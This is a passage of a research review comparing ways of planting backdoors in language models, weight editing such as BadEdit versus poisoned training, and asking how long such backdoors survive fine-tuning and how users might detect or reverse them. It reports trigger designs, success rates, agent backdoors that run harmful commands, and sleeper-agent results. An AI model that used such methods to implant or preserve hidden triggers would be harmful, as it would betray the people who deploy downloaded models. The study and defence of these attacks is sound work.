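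### Possible reasons for the weaker results

In the BackdoorLLM paper, Li and colleagues argue that the results on Llama are weaker because larger models have more redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find and change the key-value pairs that would tie the trigger to the output. Their evidence in that discussion is the comparison between models, but the models differ in more than size. For instance, both larger models were instruction-tuned and GPT-2 was not.

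Size alone doesn't explain other results. In the original BadEdit paper, Li and colleagues reported SST-2 success rates of 97.55% on Llama-2-7B and 98.69% on Llama-2-13B. MEGen worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of the models that partly resisted BadEdit in the benchmark. Although Llama-3.2-1B is smaller than GPT2-XL, the edit flipped only about a fifth of the SST-2 reviews that counted.

In the original paper's one experiment on model size, Li and colleagues edited models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights using different numbers of examples. With 5 to 11 examples, the success rate was considerably higher on the smallest model than on the largest, but with 15 it was high on all three. Larger models may therefore need more examples, which is compatible with redundancy. But the experiment didn't measure redundancy, and it gives no evidence that larger models are immune to the attack.

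Instruction tuning doesn't explain the pattern either. MEGen succeeded on a chat model, and the models that resisted BadEdit in the 2026 survey had no instruction tuning.

In that survey, Li and colleagues suggest that newer models are deeper, so later layers may dilute an edit to only two layers before it reaches the output. They didn't test this. But GPT2-XL has 48 layers, more than Llama-3.2-1B (16), Llama-3.2-3B (28) or Qwen3-4B (36), and BadEdit worked on it almost perfectly. The original experiments on Llama-2 and Falcon also edited only two layers and had success rates above 91%.

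The edit may also just need settings that suit the particular model and prompt. The survey reused the examples from the original paper, and the benchmark used its published settings, although its authors repeated the process to get the best result. Small mismatches can matter. On GPT2-XL, the zero-shot success rate on SST-2 fell from 100% to 61.49% when the prompt's word for the target label was "Bad" instead of "Negative". The stored value works best for a particular word and only partly carries over to a synonym.

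Separating these explanations would require testing the edit on several sizes of one model family, with and without instruction tuning, and choosing new settings for each model. This experiment would have to come before testing whether backdoors persist in newer models, because if an edit has little effect when the model is released, fine-tuning has almost nothing to remove.

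## Do the encoder methods fail on multi-task and few-shot language models?

In the BadEdit paper, Li and colleagues justify their method partly by arguing that earlier weight poisoning suits encoder models with a single classification task but suits generative models poorly. Their reason is that people use one generative model for many tasks and often don't train it at all. They claim that the older methods need a classifier and a known task, damage the model's other abilities, use too much data, and produce backdoors that work less well when the prompt contains solved examples. These claims are separate, so a method could fail on one point and do well on the rest.

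*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) requires that a backdoored prompted model do no worse than the original on other tasks, in addition to the usual two conditions of attack success and clean accuracy. The attacker has to meet these conditions without fully knowing how the user will prompt the model.

### Classifiers and known tasks

Layerwise poisoning is the only older method that strictly needs a classifier, because its loss uses one after every layer. Plain poisoned training can use any loss that suits the model. For example, to apply BadNet to GPT2-XL, Li and colleagues put each review in a prompt ending in "Sentiment:" and trained the model to predict the label as the next word.

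RIPPLe's penalty should work with the same loss, since it only compares two gradients. Li and colleagues didn't test RIPPLe, but Zhan and colleagues made a backdoor in a generative model, a coding agent, more durable partly by aligning the two gradients.

The need for a known task is a more serious limitation, but BadEdit shares it, since its attacker also chooses a task and a target output and collects examples of that task. The edit also depends partly on the wording of the prompt, not only on the word for the target label. On GPT-J, the success rate for news stories fell from 100% to 81.77% when Li and colleagues asked for the topic in different words.

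### Attacks that need no known task

Several attacks from 2021, including BadPre and one by Shen and colleagues, don't depend on the user's task. Shen and colleagues tie the trigger to a fixed representation instead of a label. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses the same principle, with a separate representation for each of several triggers.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trained BERT on text from books to minimize the sum of two losses, L = L_BD + L_PT. L_PT is the ordinary pre-training loss, which keeps the model useful. L_BD is low when every text containing the trigger t gets the same preset vector v_t, regardless of the rest of the text. When a user later adds a classifier, it receives similar vectors for all texts with that trigger, so it gives them the same label.

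The attacker can't choose this label in advance because the user's classifier doesn't exist yet. Suppose the classifier outputs "positive" when w · h is above zero and "negative" otherwise, where h is the text's representation and w is a set of weights that start at small random values. Suppose also that v_t is (0, 1) and the user's clean texts all have representations along the first direction. If w starts at (0.02, −0.01), training might change it to (3, −0.01), which separates the clean texts well. The trigger's score is still −0.01, so the model outputs "negative". If the second weight had started at 0.01, the output would have been "positive".

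In a real model the representations overlap, so the user's data have some influence. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that a trigger's label changed with the random seed of the fine-tuning run. They used six triggers with widely separated vectors, so that each label would probably have at least one trigger. If each trigger were equally likely to produce either of two labels, independently of the others, all six would produce the same label in one run out of 32. With more than six classes, six triggers can't cover every label.

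The attack worked well on film reviews, toxic language and spam, the three tasks tested. After fine-tuning, the success rate for each label was between 91.9% and 100% on BERT and between 96.7% and 100% on RoBERTa, a similar encoder. Performance on clean inputs stayed within half a point of the unpoisoned models'. The attack also did better on spam with one trigger per email than Shen and colleagues' attack, which needed five or six insertions.

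These figures are somewhat favorable to the attack, since they take the best rate for each label and the user trained at a low learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Higher learning rates reduced the success rate considerably. Results also varied between runs. The rate for "negative" on BERT averaged 93.05% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 13.69. Since no run can exceed 100%, one must have reached only about two-thirds while the others were close to 100%.

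Tokens that appeared in the user's data made much weaker triggers, with an average success rate below 20% on spam. Tokens whose vectors were less similar to those in the data worked better. The overlap of keys would predict both results.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested only classification and left systems such as chatbots to later work. Their idea probably doesn't transfer neatly to a prompted generative model. The attacker publishes that model's output layer with the rest of the weights, and so knows which word a fixed representation will produce. The attacker therefore controls the output, but the backdoor no longer works across tasks, because "negative" can answer a question about sentiment but not one about history.

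### What the trigger does on the wrong task

RIPPLe, layerwise poisoning and BadEdit prepare a backdoor for a particular task, but the user may choose a different task. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied what the trigger does in that case. They poisoned BERT, BART, T5 and a small GPT-2 using film reviews or news stories, with "Trump", "Bolshevik" or "Twitter" as the trigger. They then replaced the classifier with one for an unrelated task and trained only that classifier, on clean data. Finally, they compared the labels for ordinary test texts before and after replacing the first word with the trigger.

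One BERT model had learned to call any film review with "Trump" in it negative. Its new task was DBPedia, which sorts short descriptions into 14 classes such as companies, villages and films. The model labelled 99.88% of the triggered texts "Animal", compared with 6.09% of the clean ones. Zhang, Shen and colleagues measure such shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

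P(x) is the share of triggered texts that get label x, and Q(x) is the share of clean texts that do. D is zero when P and Q are identical. Here it is 2.79, almost all of it from the "Animal" term, 0.9988 × log(0.9988 ÷ 0.0609).

Some of the labels seem related in meaning to the backdoor's original target. A news backdoor aimed at "Business" sent DBPedia texts to "Company", and one aimed at "Sports" sent them to "Athlete". But one aimed at "Sci/Tech" sent them to "Animal", so Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that similarity of meaning isn't the underlying cause. They also found that triggered and clean texts form clearly separate clusters in the model's last layer. Poisoned training for a single label therefore seems to unintentionally produce something like the fixed representation that task-agnostic attacks are designed to create.

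*The Ripple Effect* calls these effects backdoor complications. They are common but vary in size. A BART model's divergence was below 0.05 on eight of ten further tasks when the target was "positive", but above 0.5 on seven of them when the target was "negative". Complications also occurred in the generative model OPT-1.3B. When classifying whether tweets were about real disasters, it split clean tweets equally between the two labels but gave 98.8% of triggered tweets the same label.

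*Backdoor Complications* (2026), from the German information security research centre CISPA, extends the work to attacks that target several tasks at once. It covers 3 models and 15 datasets and reports that triggered texts again collapsed into arbitrary classes.

In *The Ripple Effect*, the user trained only the new classifier, so clean training could not weaken the backdoor. Full fine-tuning might reduce the complications, which appear only when the text contains the trigger. Someone who classifies political news would often see the trigger "Trump" and might notice the odd labels, but a user whose texts never contain the trigger "cf" would see nothing unusual.

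BadEdit may have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested edited models on unrelated tasks, but only with clean inputs, so their results don't show what the trigger does on those tasks.

Poisoned training can avoid most complications. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained BERT on four other tasks together with the backdoor. On a product-classification task outside those four, the divergence fell from 0.96 to 0.001, while the backdoor still worked on 99.75% of triggered film reviews.

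However, these backdoors didn't always carry over to a new dataset for the same task. When the user trained a new classifier on SST-2, the success rate for one BART model was 61.50%. The success rate formula in *The Ripple Effect* appears to count reviews that already had the target label, in which case a clean model would score about 50%.

### Damage to ordinary performance

Damage on clean text is a bigger problem for an attacker, because any user can notice it. Li and colleagues poisoned GPT2-XL and GPT-J for sentiment classification, then tested them on two unrelated tasks: CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, and ZsRE, which asks for facts about people and things. The table gives the percentage of exact matches on CoQA and the accuracy on ZsRE after poisoning with 15 examples and with the full dataset, except for BadEdit, which used only 15 examples.

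| Model | Method | CoQA, 15 examples | CoQA, full data | ZsRE, 15 examples | ZsRE, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (44.5 and 34.1 before poisoning) | BadNet | 33.4 | 31.6 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| | Layerwise | 39.1 | 37.9 | 32.4 | 31.1 |
| | Logit anchoring | 34.6 | 33.4 | 30.4 | 28.9 |
| | BadEdit | 44.3 | – | 34.1 | – |
| GPT-J (55.6 and 38.9 before poisoning) | BadNet | 37.5 | 40.2 | 24.8 | 31.4 |
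| | Layerwise | 35.7 | 41.4 | 21.3 | 24.8 |
| | Logit anchoring | 36.7 | 44.1 | 25.2 | 27.1 |
| | BadEdit | 55.5 | – | 38.6 | – |

Every trained baseline damaged the models substantially, while BadEdit did almost no damage. With the full dataset, BadNet lowered GPT2-XL's CoQA score by 29% and the layerwise baseline lowered it by 15%. On GPT-J, the layerwise baseline lowered the score by 26%, although it trained only a tenth of the weights. An attacker could not easily hide losses like these when passing the model off as a good general-purpose one.

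Li and colleagues say that training on more data does more damage because it changes the weights more. The GPT2-XL results fit this only weakly, since training on 15 examples with BadNet had already reduced the CoQA score by 25%. On GPT-J, all three baselines instead did better on both unrelated tasks after training on the full dataset than after training on 15 examples. One possible reason is the learning rate, which for BadNet was 10⁻⁴ with 15 examples and 2 × 10⁻⁵ with the full dataset.

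The table also doesn't show whether the losses come from the backdoor or from narrow training. Training a general model only on film reviews may make it worse at answering questions, even if the reviews are clean. Li and colleagues compare the poisoned models with untouched ones, not with models fine-tuned on clean SST-2. If clean fine-tuning causes the same losses, they come from the choice of training data, and a user who only wants a sentiment classifier would lose those abilities anyway.

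Results on encoders suggest that an attacker who implants a backdoor by training could avoid much of the damage. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues trained with the ordinary pre-training loss as well as the backdoor loss, and their models did about as well as clean ones on all three tasks after fine-tuning. Similarly, an attacker could mix general text into the poisoned training data for a generative model. None of the baselines in the BadEdit paper test this. The closest, logit anchoring, preserves the model's outputs only on clean examples from the attacked task.

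### Solved examples in the prompt

Li and colleagues suggest that solved examples in a prompt make the model more likely to answer correctly, which weakens the backdoor. The table gives their SST-2 results, in percent, for models that the attacker poisoned with 15 examples and that had no further training.

| Model | Method | Zero-shot success | Few-shot success | Few-shot clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
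| GPT2-XL | None | 0.00 | 0.46 | 86.12 |
| | BadNet | 73.65 | 75.23 | 52.64 |
| | Layerwise | 91.21 | 0.00 | 51.61 |
| | Logit anchoring | 54.68 | 78.06 | 82.50 |
| | BadEdit | 100 | 100 | 86.08 |
| GPT-J | None | 0.00 | 0.27 | 92.66 |
| | BadNet | 95.02 | 0.00 | 49.08 |
| | Layerwise | 67.88 | 0.00 | 50.92 |
| | Logit anchoring | 90.13 | 93.46 | 73.05 |
| | BadEdit | 100 | 100 | 92.55 |

The layerwise backdoors stopped working completely, but the models were also useless on clean reviews. GPT-J's clean accuracy of 50.92% is again exactly the share of positive reviews in the test set, so the model probably answered "positive" to every review, with or without the trigger. GPT2-XL's score differed by only six correct answers. This is an inference from the totals, since the paper doesn't list individual answers. If it is right, the backdoors failed because the models were broken, and the result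 doesn't show that solved examples can override a backdoor in a working model.

BadNet's clean accuracy on GPT-J, 49.08%, is the share of negative reviews, which suggests that the model labelled every clean review negative. Since "negative" was the attacker's target, the attack success rate should then have been close to 100%, but it was zero. This may be because Li and colleagues counted only positive reviews that the model labelled correctly without the trigger, and there would be none if the model never answered "positive".

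Logit anchoring gives a better test because it left the models able to do the task. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised its success rate on SST-2 in both models. On news stories, the rate hardly changed on GPT2-XL (84.84% to 84.44%) but fell from 86.88% to 68.76% on GPT-J. So few-shot prompts can weaken a trained backdoor, but not reliably.

The same is true of edited backdoors. When Li and colleagues changed the prompt format or the word for the target label, BadEdit's success rate was higher with solved examples than without in seven of eight comparisons. On GPT-J with "Bad" as the label word, the rate was 79.23% with examples and 58.33% without. The examples may have helped by showing the model which word to use. But in the BackdoorLLM benchmark, solved examples greatly weakened BadEdit's backdoor in Llama-2.

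Li and colleagues didn't run few-shot tests on the baselines that had the full dataset. They considered the comparison unfair because those models had already trained on the task. The few-shot tests therefore leave out the strongest trained backdoors, so they can't show that poisoned training in general fails with few-shot prompts.

### The cost of data

Poisoned training needs more examples than editing, but not always the full dataset. On GPT2-XL, BadNet's success rate at release rose from 73.65% with 15 examples to 89.49% with 150 and 97.37% with 1,500, two points below its rate with the full dataset. Training on the 1,500 examples took half an hour. The layerwise baseline also worked almost perfectly at release when Li and colleagues used the full dataset, so its weak results with 15 examples don't mean it can't attack generative models in general.

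Editing takes far less time and memory. On GPT2-XL, BadEdit took two minutes and 10.4 GB of graphics memory, while BadNet took over two hours and 60 GB with the full dataset. On GPT-J, BadEdit took about six minutes and BadNet about four and a half hours. The difference would matter to someone with a home computer, but an attacker who can rent a large graphics processor for an afternoon could run either method, and the SST-2 and AGNews datasets are public and free.

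Editing has a clearer advantage when there is no ready-made dataset. Li and colleagues had no suitable training set for ConvSent, the task where the backdoor makes the model express dislike of a topic, so every method used 15 examples. At release, BadNet's success rate on GPT-J was almost as high as BadEdit's. But BadNet also changed the sentiment of 73.13% of the model's answers to clean questions, compared with 1.88% for BadEdit, so much of BadNet's success may just come from the model expressing dislike of everything.

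Even here, the shortage of data may be easy to fix. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could have ChatGPT write the 15 examples that BadEdit needs. ChatGPT could just as well write 1,500 examples for training on poisoned data.

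## Is it the editing that makes a backdoor last?

In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues write that backdoors from data poisoning are "easily overwritten" by fine-tuning and that direct changes to the weights last better. But two of their examples of direct changes, RIPPLe and layerwise poisoning, are forms of poisoned training. BadEdit's results on GPT2-XL and GPT-J are better evidence for editing, although the trained backdoors in that comparison used only about 15 training examples.

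The opposing view is that a backdoor's survival depends on how it relates to the training that follows, regardless of how the attacker inserted it. If so, some backdoors inserted through training should last and some inserted through editing should fade, and researchers have found both.

### Trained backdoors that differ only in the trigger

The best evidence for the opposing view comes from Cui and colleagues, who trained backdoors into three small generative models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. Each backdoor made the model answer a film review with a refusal. For each model, they compared three backdoors that differed only in the trigger itself, keeping the trigger length, the amount of poisoned data and the number of training steps the same.

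BadNet used a string of rare tokens as its trigger. BadNet-CE, a variant, used a trigger chosen to make the attacker's output easier to learn. P-Trojan, the paper's own attack, used a trigger chosen to make the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task agree, so that clean training should strengthen the backdoor.

Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on clean SST-2 reviews. The table gives the attack success rates (%) before and after, with BadEdit for comparison.

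| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 → 70 | 46 → 0 | 87 → 4 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 → 91 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 77 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 | 53 → 54 | 49 → 53 |

On the larger Qwen model, BadNet-CE and P-Trojan both worked on every triggered review at release. Clean training then cut BadNet-CE's success rate to 4% and left P-Trojan's at 100%. The attacker inserted both backdoors in the same way, so the method of insertion can't explain the gap.

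The second round of fine-tuning, on programming and arithmetic problems, widened the gap on the other two models. BadNet-CE fell to 15% on the smaller Qwen model and 29% on Llama, while P-Trojan stayed at 99% or 100% on all three.

Gradient agreement is a plausible cause, but Cui and colleagues report it only for BadNet and P-Trojan. They also don't give the backdoors' losses at release, which can differ a lot even between backdoors that succeed every time.

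The clean training was also fairly light, with three passes over 5,000 reviews, whereas Li and colleagues fine-tuned their BadEdit models on all 67,349. The attacker had also chosen the P-Trojan trigger using the same task that the user trained on first, and agreement should help most in that case.

### When the user neglects the original task

Gradient agreement ties the backdoor to a particular task, so it should protect the backdoor only while the model stays good at that task. Cui and colleagues tested this on the larger Qwen model by changing how the user ran the second round.

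In the main test, the user mixed 2,000 clean film reviews into the programming and arithmetic data. This technique, called replay, keeps a model from forgetting what it learned earlier. The backdoor stayed at 100%, and accuracy on clean reviews was 87.8%. Without the reviews, the backdoor fell to 67% and accuracy to 80.8%. The model lost some of its skill at the task along with some of the backdoor, as the principle predicts.

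Freezing part of the model kept the backdoor at 100% and accuracy on reviews at 95.0%, but the model solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% under the other two methods. So a user who tries to protect a model's existing abilities during fine-tuning may also preserve the backdoor.

Even without replay, 67% is far above the 0% that plain poisoning left on this model. The order of training made little difference. When the user trained on programming and arithmetic first and on film reviews second, the success rates were 99% and 98%. P-Trojan's success rate also stayed at 100% when the attacker targeted arithmetic problems instead of reviews, and when the user retrained a model poisoned with SST-2 to sort reviews into five classes instead of two.

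### The edited backdoor in the same experiment

BadEdit's success rate barely changed on the two larger models. After both rounds of fine-tuning, it was 52% on Qwen and 55% on Llama. Taken at face value, this is the clearest evidence that edits persist, because the success rate of plain poisoned training fell sharply on the same models.

But a model with no backdoor could also score about 50% if the count includes reviews that were already negative, and Cui and colleagues don't say whether it does.

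After the edit, the smallest model classified only 70.2% of clean reviews correctly, and BadEdit's success rate was 69%. Clean training raised the model's accuracy to 90.3% and lowered the success rate to 48%. If the success rate includes reviews that were already negative, these results could occur without a backdoor. A damaged model that mislabels 30% of reviews will label 69% of all reviews negative if about five in six of its mistakes are positive reviews labeled negative. Clean training would correct most of these mistakes and bring the share back to about half, whether or not the reviews contained a trigger.

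The other figures also fit this reading. Eight of the nine BadEdit rates, across three models and three stages, lie between 48% and 55%. If a real backdoor worked on half of the positive reviews, its success rate would probably vary more between models. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues left out reviews that were already negative, and BadEdit flipped only 20.7% of the rest on Llama-3.2-1B.

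However, Cui and colleagues may have counted only positive reviews. If so, the rates are well above ordinary error, and the edits on the two larger models worked about half the time and didn't fade at all. The published figures don't settle the question, but Cui and colleagues could settle it by reporting how often the edited models call the same reviews negative without the trigger.

### What fine-tuning does to edited facts

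Edited facts are easier to interpret, because an unedited model rarely gives the new, false answer. Cheng and colleagues edited facts into several models and then fine-tuned them on commonsense questions that had nothing to do with the edits. On zsRE, where an edit counts as successful only if the model produces the new answer, the success rate fell by an average of 38.1% under full fine-tuning and 28.7% under LoRA. (Two of the paper's tables disagree about which column is LoRA, so the second figure may be 29.9%.)

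These averages combine very different results from different models. Under full fine-tuning, the average fall was 4.5% on GPT-J, 35.4% on GPT2-XL and 74.4% on Llama 2. The table gives the success rates for 100 edits, in percent.

| Editing method | Model | Before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 99.1 | 98.0 | 88.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 80.0 | 81.2 | 58.4 |
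| MEMIT | Llama 2 | 86.0 | 22.7 | 76.3 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 99.3 | 98.5 | 84.7 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 97.2 | 18.0 | 67.8 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 2 | 93.3 | 21.8 | 58.0 |

Larger batches of edits also faded. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.5% after LoRA fine-tuning and to 24.4% after full fine-tuning.

The MEMIT rows for GPT-J and GPT2-XL are the best evidence in this study that edits can last. BadEdit uses a similar formula, and Li and colleagues tested it with full fine-tuning on the same two models. But the study's full fine-tuning removed about three-quarters of MEMIT's successful edits on Llama 2, so BadEdit's persistence may also depend partly on the choice of model. Li and colleagues didn't fine-tune the Llama 2 models they edited. Qiu and colleagues did fine-tune an edited Llama 2 model, and its backdoor survived, but they used a form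 of LoRA. In the table, LoRA removed far fewer of MEMIT's edits on Llama 2 than full fine-tuning did.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts that a model had learned in pre-training. They chose 50 facts that the model knew well and replaced each with a false one, using three methods: ROME, ordinary training of a single layer, and MALMEN, in which a separate network learns to calculate the weight changes. They continued each edit until the model gave the new answer, so every method started with a 100% success rate.

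After instruction tuning, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights still gave 37.4% of the false answers inserted with ROME, 63.4% of those inserted by training one layer, and 81.5% of those inserted with MALMEN. It also retained about 82% of a separate set of facts from pre-training. The edits had already lowered that figure from 100% to about 80% before instruction tuning. Fine-tuning therefore did a lot of damage to ROME's edits but little to what the model had learned in pre-training.

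Editing had no consistent effect here, since ROME's backdoor lasted less well than the trained one and MALMEN's lasted better. Wen and Zhang also changed different layers with each method, training layer 1 and applying ROME to layer 6 and MALMEN to the last six layers. In GPT2-XL, moving the edit among the early layers made little difference, so the choice of layer may not explain why ROME did worse than training. MALMEN's result is harder to reconcile with the argument for layerwise poisoning, which predicts that changes in the last layers fade fastest.

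How the methods ranked for durability also depended on the user's fine-tuning data. On GPT2-XL, ROME and MEMIT did worst after fine-tuning on web text, film reviews or instructions, but ROME did best after fine-tuning on other facts in the same short format as the edits. Wen and Zhang suggest that an edit survives better when the later training data has a similar format. This supports the opposing view, because ROME's edits went from among the least durable to the most durable when only the later training data changed.

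### Is a fact a fair stand-in for a trigger?

The prompt for an edited fact is made of ordinary words, so its key probably overlaps with the keys of much other text. A rare trigger's key should overlap less. This difference could make edited facts fade much faster than backdoors, even if the attacker used the same editing formula for both.

Wen and Zhang's experiment partly addresses this. They removed every fine-tuning text that contained a key word from the edited facts, and many of the facts still faded, so fine-tuning can erase an edited fact without mentioning it. For example, they used ROME to make GPT2-XL complete "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Apple". The model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2% after the edit, 29.7% after less than half a pass over the web text, and 4.9% after 1.2 passes. By then, "Intel" was the most likely answer.

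Removing the words doesn't remove all of the overlap, though. Text about other technology companies may produce similar keys, and the rise of "Intel" suggests that related knowledge was competing with the edit. A string like "cf" isn't related to other text in this way. But a trigger appears inside a review that has its own correct label, and clean training on reviews makes the model better at predicting that label.

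Whether an edit lasts may depend on its answer as well as its prompt. Cheng and colleagues read through individual cases and noticed that lasting edits often had common words as answers, such as "English" and "piano", while edits with rarer answers, such as "Lecanorales", tended to disappear. BadEdit's targets include the common words "negative" and "sports". The pattern is only an impression from examples, though, and Cheng and colleagues also list more familiar words, such as "Poland" and "Philadelphia", among the erased answers.

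Varied examples may also help a backdoor edit survive fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang think that pre-trained facts last partly because they appeared in many different phrasings during training. If they are right, the 15 or so texts used to create a BadEdit backdoor should give it some of the same protection.

Edited facts are therefore good evidence that a calculated weight change is not stable in itself, but they are a poor guide to how fast a backdoor with a rare trigger will fade. BadEdit with a common word as the trigger would be a closer comparison. Li and colleagues made such backdoors but measured them only before fine-tuning.

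### Poisoned data that survived later training

An attacker who can only supply training data has less control than one who releases altered weights. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoned data alone could still create a lasting backdoor. They pre-trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then instruction-tuned the models and applied preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

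Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, and another made it repeat its prompt. The third gave the model false beliefs or a preference for certain products, but it wasn't a backdoor because it had no trigger. The fourth, meant to override safety training, didn't measurably persist.

The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. After both kinds of tuning, it worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, while without the trigger, the poisoned models' answers were no more garbled than a clean model's. It also survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, or one million out of 100 billion.

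These results contradict the claim that later training easily overwrites backdoors from poisoned data, but they don't show how much that training weakened each backdoor. For most of the attacks, Zhang, Rando and colleagues could not measure success properly before tuning, because the models had not yet learned to hold a conversation. They call an attack persistent if the tuned model differs measurably from a clean one, even if the backdoor has lost most of its strength.

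*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes the earlier findings on persistence as inconclusive, partly because the largest models in that work had less training than is usual for their size. Its own results suggest that continued training on clean data may eventually remove some backdoors.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed backdoors through a longer sequence of clean training. They again poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor made the agent run a harmful command. In the model with 4 billion weights, it succeeded 92.0% of the time after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Unpoisoned models never produced the command.

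This success rate is more generous than the usual one because it counts a prompt as a success if the agent runs the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, the rate would be 1 − 0.92³², or about 93%. The figures show that the backdoor kept its strength through the last two stages, but not that it worked in most attempts.

The trigger in this test was ordinary text that can occur in a file path. When the trigger was a rare string, the final success rate was only 10.5%, so a rare trigger doesn't guarantee a strong backdoor. But the triggers were also placed differently, with the ordinary text in the user's request and the rare string in a passage attached to an unrelated task. The rare string's success rate was only 13.1% after instruction tuning, so the later stages reduced it little. Either the models never learned that backdoor well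 or instruction tuning had already weakened it.

Hu and colleagues also tried two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the ordinary-text trigger and the same share of poison, the final success rate was 92.7% for one and 3.2% for the other. As in the work of Cui and colleagues, backdoors introduced by the same route differed greatly in how well they survived.

Earlier evidence indicated that poisoned training can create lasting backdoors without any editing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that later safety training on clean data didn't reliably remove them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out that this involved a large amount of malicious data after pre-training, which is a less realistic route for an outsider.

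Other trained backdoors only partly survive fine-tuning. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found in *MetaBackdoor* that a backdoor triggered by input length still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on unrelated news stories.

### An experiment that would decide

These studies show that editing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a backdoor to last. It could still help when everything else is equal. A test of this would have to use the same model, trigger, target and starting success rate, and vary only the method of insertion. Wen and Zhang came closest, but they studied facts rather than backdoors and changed different layers with each method.

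GPT2-XL would be a good model to start with, because both BadEdit and poisoned training on a full dataset work almost perfectly on it at release. The experimenter would make three versions of the model with the same rare trigger and the target "negative":

- one with BadEdit's calculated change
- one with poisoned training of only the matrices that BadEdit changes
- one with poisoned training of all the weights

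The three models should match in clean accuracy, backdoor loss and success rate. All three would then go through the same clean fine-tuning. A fourth model with no backdoor would go through it too, to show how often ordinary errors produce the target label.

The test should count only positive reviews. SST-2's development set has 444 of them, enough to measure a success rate near 50% to within about two or three points. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much the success rate varies between training runs. The experimenter should also try a higher learning rate and an unrelated task, because both changed the ranking of methods in earlier studies.

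If the edited backdoor outlasted the one trained into the same matrices, editing itself would explain the difference. If those two survived equally well and both outlasted the backdoor trained into all the weights, the difference would come from which weights were changed rather than how. If all three survived equally well, BadEdit's original lead probably came from comparing it with backdoors trained on 15 examples.

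The experimenter could test the opposing view with the same models by measuring, before fine-tuning, how well each backdoor's gradient agrees with that of the user's task. If gradient agreement and initial loss predicted survival equally well for edited and trained backdoors, knowing how a backdoor was inserted would not improve the prediction. The comparison would then be worth repeating on Llama 2, where full fine-tuning erased most of the edited facts that survived in GPT-J.

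## Can the user of downloaded weights find or remove the backdoor?

Kurita and colleagues suggest training at a high learning rate, which comes close to the view that users need no special defence because adapting a model to their own task overwrites any backdoor. Cui and colleagues take the opposite view, that a backdoor can persist unless someone deliberately removes it.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the first view fairly directly in *Backdoor Collapse*. They trained backdoors into Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using a word, a phrase or a whole paragraph as the trigger. The backdoor made the model begin its answer about a film review with "Aha", which a clean model would almost never do. Further training on clean data cut the success rate of the one-word backdoor in Mistral from 90.2% to 1.6%, and that of the phrase backdoor from 96.6% to 22.8%. In the other seven combinations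 of model and trigger, the success rate stayed above 78%. So ordinary fine-tuning sometimes cleans a model, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it has.

The user can instead try a method designed to detect or remove backdoors. Depending on the method, the user may need to start with a trusted copy of the model, clean data or a good guess about the trigger.

### Checking where the file came from

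The easiest check is to compare checksums. A checksum is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one weight. Kurita and colleagues recommend this check as standard practice for downloaded software. It reveals when an attacker has posted altered weights as a mirror of a well-known model, provided the user gets the reference checksum from the original publisher and not from the mirror.

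A matching checksum proves only that the file is the one the publisher released. If the attacker published the file, for instance as a model specialised for the user's field, the checksum will match even though the weights contain a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore think that independent auditors also need ways to find backdoors.

Checksums can also differ for harmless reasons, for example because someone stored the same weights at lower precision. A user with a trusted original can then subtract one set of weights from the other. BadEdit changes only three layers of GPT2-XL, so only those layers would differ by more than rounding, which would show where the edit is. Poisoned training of the whole model would leave differences everywhere, which would at least show that the file isn't a plain copy.

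Comparing the weights with a trusted copy of the original model is much less useful when the publisher describes the model as fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes the weights even when no backdoor is added. A user who has a trusted copy and only wants the original model can use that copy.

### Finding and reversing edits

Without a trusted original, the user has to recognise an edit from the altered weights alone. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, use the fact that any weight matrix is a sum of simple components:

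W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one input direction (v) and produces one output direction (u), and the components are ordered by size (σ). ROME edits a fact by adding one such component. Youssef and colleagues reasoned that the addition must be large to outweigh the old answer, so it should be among the largest components of the edited matrix. Removing those components should restore the old answer.

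They tested this on 310 edited facts. The table gives the percentage of edits that still worked and the percentage of original answers that returned after they removed the largest component or the 15 largest.

| Model | Edits left, 1 removed | Answers restored, 1 removed | Edits left, 15 removed | Answers restored, 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
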